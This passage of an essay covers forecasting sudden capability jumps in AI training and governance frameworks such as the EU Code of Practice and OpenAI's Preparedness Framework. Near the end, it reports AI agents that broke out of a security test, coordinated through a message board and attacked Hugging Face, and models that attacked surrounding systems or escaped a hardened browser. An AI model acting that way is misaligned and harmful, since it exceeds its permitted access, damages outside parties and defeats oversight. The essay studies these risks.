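Several preprints from 2026 propose other signals and test them on grokking. None has been peer-reviewed, and all use small networks on simple tasks, with few runs per setting.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the parameters change. The method trains the network for one step on one batch of data and then one step on another, and compares the result with that of using the batches in the reverse order. If the slope were the same everywhere, the order would make no difference, so the gap between the two results indicates curvature. The method gives a warning when the gap, adjusted for step length, exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the warning came 600 to 1,600 steps before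 the network generalised. The new experiments add two tasks: translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested.

The alarm went off before the jump in nearly every run that grokked, but the lead time ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps. In two runs on the command task, with the same settings but different seeds, the alarm went off at step 1,500 both times. One network generalised 2,500 steps later and the other 14,500 steps later.

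Xu reports that the lead time grows as a power of the total time to the jump, with an exponent of 1.18 on the command task, and argues that this makes the lead time predictable. But the lead time is the total time minus the step at which the alarm went off, and the alarm nearly always came early, so the two had to rise together. A timer that went off at step 1,000 in each of the same 11 runs, without measuring anything, would give an exponent of 1.21 and almost as good a fit (an R² of 0.985, against Xu's 0.990).

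The evidence that curvature plays some part in grokking is better. When Xu suppressed the related movements of the weights, grokking came later or not at all on all three tasks. This result does not show how often the alarm is false. Xu counts no false positives among six comparison runs without weight decay, but the count records only that those networks did not grok. In the earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature in such runs still grew 30- to 50-fold, more than the tenfold rise the alarm requires, though it might not have reached the alarm's fixed minimum.

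Truong and colleagues measure how widely a network's activity spreads over the directions available to it. They record the activity just before the output layer for 512 examples, find the share pₖ of its variation that lies in each of d independent directions, and calculate the spectral entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ·ln pₖ / ln d.

H is 1 if the variation is equal in all directions and 0 if it lies in only one. With the 128 directions used here, an even spread over 19 of them gives H ≈ 0.61.

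In ten runs on addition modulo 97, H dropped quickly before every jump, on average 1,020 steps ahead. The jumps came at step 14,360 on average, when H had reached about 0.609. Truong and colleagues fitted a formula for the time left:

remaining steps ≈ 245,000·(H − 0.609)^1.65.

At H = 0.709, for example, the fit gives about 5,500 steps. It leaves almost half of the variation unexplained, and the 95 per cent interval for a single run is ±6,000 steps, nearly six times the average lead.

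Truong and colleagues also report an average error of 4.1 per cent, but that figure is for forecasts made immediately before the jump, when answering "now" would have been almost exactly right. They count their average advance warning of 12,370 steps from the first forecast within 20 per cent of the truth, which a forecaster can identify only after the jump.

The threshold is an average of the values of H at the jump, so finding it requires other runs that have already finished. In five further runs on the same task, these values ranged from 0.555 to 0.654, and three of the networks jumped while H was still above 0.609. Suppose H is now 0.70 in a network that will jump at 0.654. The formula predicts 4,700 more steps, but only about 1,500 if it uses the network's own threshold.

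The threshold also varies by task. It was about 0.589 for subtraction and multiplication, and 0.655 for combining permutations of five objects. A forecaster who used the addition threshold for the permutation task would expect the jump later than it happens. On the permutation task, Truong and colleagues detected the quick drop beforehand in only five of ten runs, which they attribute to the short time before the jump.

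A false alarm occurred in a plain network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41. It memorised its examples, and H fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, yet test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. The network's match with waves around a circle never rose above about 0.05. Checking that match would have ruled out the false alarm, but the check requires knowing the solution.

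*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) reports more consistent warning times, using a signal measured on examples that the network had not trained on. The signal is the ratio of the distance between groups of examples with different answers to the spread within each group. The alarm goes off when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before the jump, with an average of 950. Two other signals did worse in the same runs. The overall size of the weights crossed its alarm level only after the jump, and a signal based on averaged gradients came about 2,000 steps before the jump in three runs and 300 to 6,500 steps after it in the other five.

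Even so, Golwala's alarm came 400 steps before the jump in a single run on addition and 14,800 steps before it in a single run on permutations, so the alarm alone does not show when the jump will happen. It also requires test questions with known answers, which a developer may not have for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

A whole run took Truong and colleagues about five minutes on one graphics card, so their average lead lasted only seconds. Steps take longer in a large model. If the same numbers of steps applied to the hypothetical run of a million steps in 100 days, which nobody has shown, the intervals would be:

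| Interval | Steps | Clock time |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest lead in Xu's new experiments | 200 | 29 minutes |
| Formation of induction heads | 250 | 36 minutes |
| Xu's leads on modular arithmetic | 600–1,600 | 1.4–3.8 hours |
| Golwala's average lead | 950 | 2.3 hours |
| Average lead of Truong and colleagues | 1,020 | 2.4 hours |
| Margin of error on their forecasts | ±6,000 | ±14 hours |
| Longest lead in Xu's new experiments | 112,000 | 11 days |

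Monitoring also has to be frequent enough to catch a fast change. Xu measured every 100 to 500 steps, depending on the learning rate. At 500-step intervals, a change as fast as the formation of induction heads could begin and end between two measurements.

A signal that works for one transition may miss another. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained two kinds of network far beyond the usual stopping point. One classified handwritten digits and reached its best test accuracy after about a million steps. By ten million steps, its test accuracy had fallen to about 50%, although it still classified its training examples perfectly. Several measures that had tracked the first transition, including the size of the weights, failed to identify the second. A step count for the first transition would not have given warning of the second either. The collapse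 occurred without weight decay, and adding weight decay made it milder.

### Waiting past the threshold

A network can also stay in its old state after a better one becomes available. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) studies this metastability in a 170-parameter network that only multiplies and adds, and has two features of its data to learn. The control parameter is the strength of weight decay, the penalty on large weights. When the penalty is weak enough, the best solution uses both features. A network that lacks one can still get stuck, because the small weights it would first form on the missing feature increase the penalty more than they reduce the error. A barrier therefore separates the two states, like the one between the valleys in a first-order transition.

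Ersoy and Wiesner started the same network from three different states, with the same penalty, learning rate and batch size. The network found both features in about 10 epochs when it started from random weights. When it started with one feature, it stayed in that state for about 5,500 epochs and then changed abruptly. When it started with neither, it took more than 7,000 epochs to find the first feature and more than 10,000 to find both. In another test, with only 25 training examples, a trapped network reproduced the usual grokking curve, with test error staying flat for about 1,500 epochs before it fell.

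The randomness of training eventually pushes the network over the barrier, since each batch gives a slightly different gradient. This noise increases with the learning rate η and decreases with the batch size B. The standard theory of such escapes gives an average waiting time of

τ = τ₀·e^(c·B/η),

where τ₀ is a constant and c depends on the height of the barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate tenfold with the batch size fixed at 64. The logarithm of the waiting time followed the predicted straight line closely, with an R² of 0.991. They did not vary the batch size, so that half of the prediction remains untested.

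Because the ratio B/η is in the exponent, ordinary changes to a run can greatly change the average wait. If c·B/η is 5, lowering the learning rate by a fifth makes the wait 3.5 times as long, doubling the batch size makes it 148 times as long, and halving the batch size cuts it to a twelfth. If large models behave this way, a model that stayed in its old state throughout its original training could leave that state soon after someone resumed training with smaller batches at the same learning rate.

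Predicting the wait is difficult even for this small network. Ersoy and Wiesner calculated a barrier of about 0.003 along the easiest path, but the measured escape times implied a barrier of 0.15, fifty times higher. They attribute the difference to all the other directions in which the weights can move. An error of that size in the exponent would make a forecast useless, so researchers have to infer the barrier from escapes that have already happened.

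Even a correct average wait would not predict when a particular run will escape. A network that has gone 5,000 epochs without escaping is no more likely to escape in the next epoch than it was at the start. About one run in ten escapes within a tenth of the average wait, and one in twenty takes more than three times the average. If a run crosses the threshold at a known step, a lasting change can occur at that step or any time after it, with no upper limit on the delay.

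Ersoy and Wiesner set the trap deliberately, so their experiments show that metastability can delay learning, but not that it causes grokking in ordinary training. They mention another group that found no barrier of the kind proposed in earlier work and suggested a slow, glass-like relaxation instead. Progress measures can help tell the two explanations apart, because they should stay flat until a trapped network escapes by chance. In Nanda's transformer, they rose throughout the plateau, which suggests a gradual change that someone who knew the mechanism could have followed. If an ability lies behind a barrier, a developer might know that training had passed the threshold and still see no further sign until the jump.

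## What could developers and regulators do with a known threshold?

A developer who knew how much compute a dangerous ability requires could stop short of that amount, or go past it with tests and safeguards ready. The amount would be an estimate, and the larger its error, the less useful it would be.

### How far below the estimate to stop

Suppose the error in the logarithm (base 10) of the estimated threshold follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. To limit the chance of crossing the true threshold, the developer has to stop at

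C_stop = C_estimate · 10^(−z·σ),

where z is 1.645 for a 5 per cent chance and 2.326 for a 1 per cent chance.

| σ | Typical error | Stop for a 5% chance of crossing | Stop for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | factor of 1.3 | 68% of the estimate | 59% |
| 0.3 | factor of 2 | 32% | 20% |
| 0.5 | factor of 3.2 | 15% | 7% |

Present methods can achieve a σ of roughly 0.3 at best. The four final forecasts by Snell and colleagues missed by about 0.04 nats on average. If reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.15, that error gives a σ of about 0.2 for a threshold at a reducible loss of 0.6 nats, and about 0.4 for one at 0.3 nats.

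Allowing for error in the forecast removes most of the warning time. When a forecast puts the jump at 4.3 times the compute of the latest model, a developer who accepts a 5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold can increase compute by only 38 per cent. If compute grows fivefold a year, it reaches that limit in 2.4 months and the estimated threshold in 10.9 months. A developer who accepts only a 1 per cent chance should have stopped before training the latest model.

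These percentages also assume that σ is known. If the developer believes it is 0.3 but it is really 0.5, the supposed 5 per cent risk is 16 per cent and the supposed 1 per cent risk is 8 per cent. The overall risk also rises with the number of dangerous abilities. With ten similar thresholds and independent errors, a 5 per cent risk of crossing each one gives a 40 per cent chance of crossing at least one.

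A margin in compute also shrinks as training methods improve. If the threshold halves every eight months, a developer that stops at a third of it will have a margin for only about 13 months.

### Who pays for stopping early

A model trained with 32 per cent of the compute has a reducible loss about 19 per cent higher, on the same scaling assumption. The developer loses revenue, and users get a worse model. If the developer trains past the threshold, most of the harm falls on people outside the company.

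Suppose a larger training run is worth 1 unit, and crossing the threshold unprepared would do 100 units of harm. The run is then worth the risk only if the chance of crossing is below 1 per cent. A developer who receives the whole benefit but bears only a fifth of the harm would accept a chance of up to 5 per cent. With σ at 0.3, that developer would stop at about a third of the estimated threshold, although stopping at about a fifth of the threshold would be better for society. This difference is a reason for regulators to help set the safety margin.

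Competition makes stopping harder to justify, because a developer who stops alone does not prevent a rival from continuing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk and announce the change publicly, and it must keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

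Events in the summer of 2026 gave some idea of how much time and compute safety precautions can take. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models, and puts the compute needed for new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the run-time compute being monitored. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

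Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might also interrupt users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, so most defenders who wanted to find flaws in their own software had to wait.

An earlier forecast would have let OpenAI start building the controls sooner, though it would not have avoided all these costs. A more precise forecast, with σ reduced from 0.3 to 0.1, would let a developer use about twice as much compute at the same 5 per cent risk.

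### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains that the Act currently treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, though this figure may change. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also has a compute threshold. Developers can calculate a model's compute before training it, so such rules apply early, but they do not predict when a particular ability will appear.

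The European threshold also serves a different purpose from a critical point. In a statement among the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted the safety rules said they had assumed that the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. They reasoned that the Act is concerned with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. To single out those models, the threshold has to rise as developers use more compute, whereas a threshold marking a fixed dangerous ability would have to fall as methods improve. If the compute needed halves every eight months, that threshold would fall from 10²⁵ to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in three years.

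The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further and requires forecasts. The Code is voluntary, as CSET notes, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. For the main systemic risks, signatories must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It can draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies, so it does not require a theory of the jump. METR's (2025) sample framework for companies includes a section for these timelines.

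The decision to go ahead depends mainly on tests. Signatories must run light evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, run-time compute or the tools a model can use. At a minimum, they must do a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and they can proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. Forecasts also matter, because signatories must act when they can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

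The Code also requires a safety margin but gives no number for it. Signatories must consider how much a model might improve after the assessment, whether the tests failed to bring out its full ability, and how accurate similar assessments have been. A regulator would need such a record of past errors to estimate σ. However, the companies set the tiers and margins themselves and must justify them to the EU's AI Office.

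Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that tiers make risk management simpler because each triggers definite precautions. That benefit doesn't depend on predicting when a model will reach a tier.

OpenAI's framework relies mostly on testing. It has two danger levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches a preset score on automated tests, it may have reached one of these levels. Experts can then investigate, and a group of company leaders makes a recommendation. A model at High requires safeguards before release, and a model at Critical requires them during development. Forecasts have a supporting role. OpenAI says it will begin work on safeguards when a model seems likely to reach a level, and will treat models "forecasted to reach Critical capability" with extreme caution,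 but it does not say how to make such a forecast.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company meets the European and Californian rules, contains tiers but no dates for reaching them. OpenAI may have made estimates that it left out of the public version, since the Code requires it to give the full version only to the AI Office. The public version does describe a safety margin, under which OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if the company can't rule that out, even without direct evidence. This guards against testing errors, but it applies only once the model exists.

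The other two frameworks also depend on tests of existing models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Under version 2.2, Anthropic fully assessed a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Those intervals determined when to test but did not predict the result. Anthropic has since replaced that version with a policy built on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests and sets the alert level low enough to leave time before a model reaches a dangerous level. Setting the alert level requires a guess about how far a model could improve before the next test, which is a modest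 kind of prediction.

### The cyber record of 2026

Cybersecurity was a favourable case for forecasting because developers had named the ability and defined a danger level, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring progress. AISI estimates the length of security tasks that models can complete, measured by the time human experts would need. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

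| Date | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Defined the Critical level for cyber abilities, without a date |
| November 2025 | AISI | Task length was doubling every 8 months |
| January 2026 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | OpenAI would reach the High level "soon" |
| February 2026 | AISI, internally | Task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| May 2026 | AISI | Two new models were well above both trends |
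| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Astra had reached Critical |

OpenAI foresaw this kind of danger well before it arrived. Its first framework included forecasting among its aims (OpenAI, 2023), and its 2025 definition of Critical came 16 months before Astra's results. A model meets that definition if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal.

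HackerNoob.tips (2026), a security news site, reports that Altman announced on 23 January that the High level was approaching, and OpenAI released the first model it treated as High the following month. For Critical, the public warning came only after OpenAI had a model to test. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion on the evening of 6 August, based on evaluations from the preceding few days and on expert assessments. The 25 days between that announcement and the final decision gave notice of a release, but the model already had the ability.

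OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that the final decision depended heavily on testing. Astra scored 100 per cent on an existing test of writing attacks for known flaws. The model might have seen some of that material in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system.

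OpenAI was less prepared for the Critical level than it had expected to be. In 2025, it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, eleven days after failing to rule out Critical, it was still announcing future changes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and says the company is still working on a framework for this.

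AISI saw the direction and speed of progress but did not forecast the Critical level. It said its evidence did not show when AI would reach any particular threshold, and that its fitted curve was not a prediction. A crude calculation shows how far off such a prediction could have been. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there would take 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at the February rate and 39 at the November rate. By May 2026, eight months later, Claude Mythos Preview was succeeding every time on all six tasks of eight hours or more.

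Six tasks are a small sample, and most had few human timings for comparison. But the fit had looked stable, because the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. Like Snell's intervals, that range described the uncertainty within the existing data and did not cover the next models.

### A steeper trend is not a transition

AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Neither case would establish a phase transition in the strict sense, because a trend plotted against release date does not separate a control parameter from model size.

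The measure itself can also make steady progress look explosive, much as exact-match scoring does. If a model makes mistakes at a constant rate and any mistake ruins the result, the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time is

T ≈ 0.223/e,

where e is the error rate per minute. A 16-minute task corresponds to about 1.4 per cent, and an eight-hour task to about 0.05 per cent. Every halving of the error rate doubles T, and T grows without limit as e approaches zero. Unlike the growth of clusters on the Bethe lattice, this growth marks no threshold between two phases, only that mistakes are becoming very rare.

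Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also solved the longest tasks nearly every time, so AISI could not tell how much further their abilities extended. It limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task because success rates without this cap were too high to calculate a task length. The broader software trend that AISI calculated from METR's data changed much less, with its doubling time falling from 4.2 months to 4.0 when AISI included Mythos Preview.

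No model had completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial attack, until a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. This jump may be smaller than it looks. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt fails ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time, so the earlier models may have been closer to success than their failures suggest.

### Dangers without a threshold

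Researchers can calculate a threshold only for an ability that someone has named. OpenAI's framework reflects this limit by making measurability one condition for tracking an ability closely. The company places other dangers, including the ability to carry out long plans without direction, in a separate research category until it has better tests. The Code requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. Such testing can find an ability that nobody had listed, but only once a model has it.

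In Down To Earth, Simon Blanchette and Emmanuelle Vaast, management researchers at McGill University, respond to this problem by distinguishing prediction from anticipation. People buy insurance without knowing whether their house will flood. Testers can likewise ask what an agent could reach or change if an assumption failed, without estimating when that will happen. Blanchette and Vaast point out that the testers whose work led to the Hugging Face attack had not anticipated the route the agents took. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and 700 of them coordinated an attack. Cybersecurity was already a named danger, but knowing the correct threshold for it would not have led the testers to look for cooperation through a message board.

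The attack also shows that harm does not depend on ability alone. It happened before OpenAI had designated any model as Critical. OpenAI later tested whether models would attack surrounding systems when given very hard or impossible security tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model, tried in 56 per cent of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. A forecast based only on ability would have wrongly rated Astra as the more likely to attack.

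How dangerous a model is also depends on its tools and the defences it faces. AISI's simulated networks had no active defences, and its models began with access that a real attacker would first have to gain, so the tests may overstate the danger. But better tools or more run-time compute can make a model more dangerous than it appeared in tests, so OpenAI regards any single test as a lower bound on ability. Anyone setting a threshold in training compute would therefore have to state the tools, run-time compute and defences it assumes. The Code partly deals with this by including tools and run-time compute in the assessment and letting companies use changes in either as triggers for new tests.

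Publishing a threshold also creates a risk, because other people could use it as a target. If researchers announced how many examples a model needs to acquire a dangerous ability, someone fine-tuning a public model would know how many to collect. A developer could also stay just below a legal limit on training compute and make up for some of the lost capability by using more compute at run time.

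The rules allow developers to keep such figures private. Signatories of the Code may publish just a summary of their framework, and OpenAI's framework allows it to redact test results for safety reasons. A regulator could therefore see the estimated threshold while the public sees only the tier, but outside researchers could not then check the estimate or the margin built on it.
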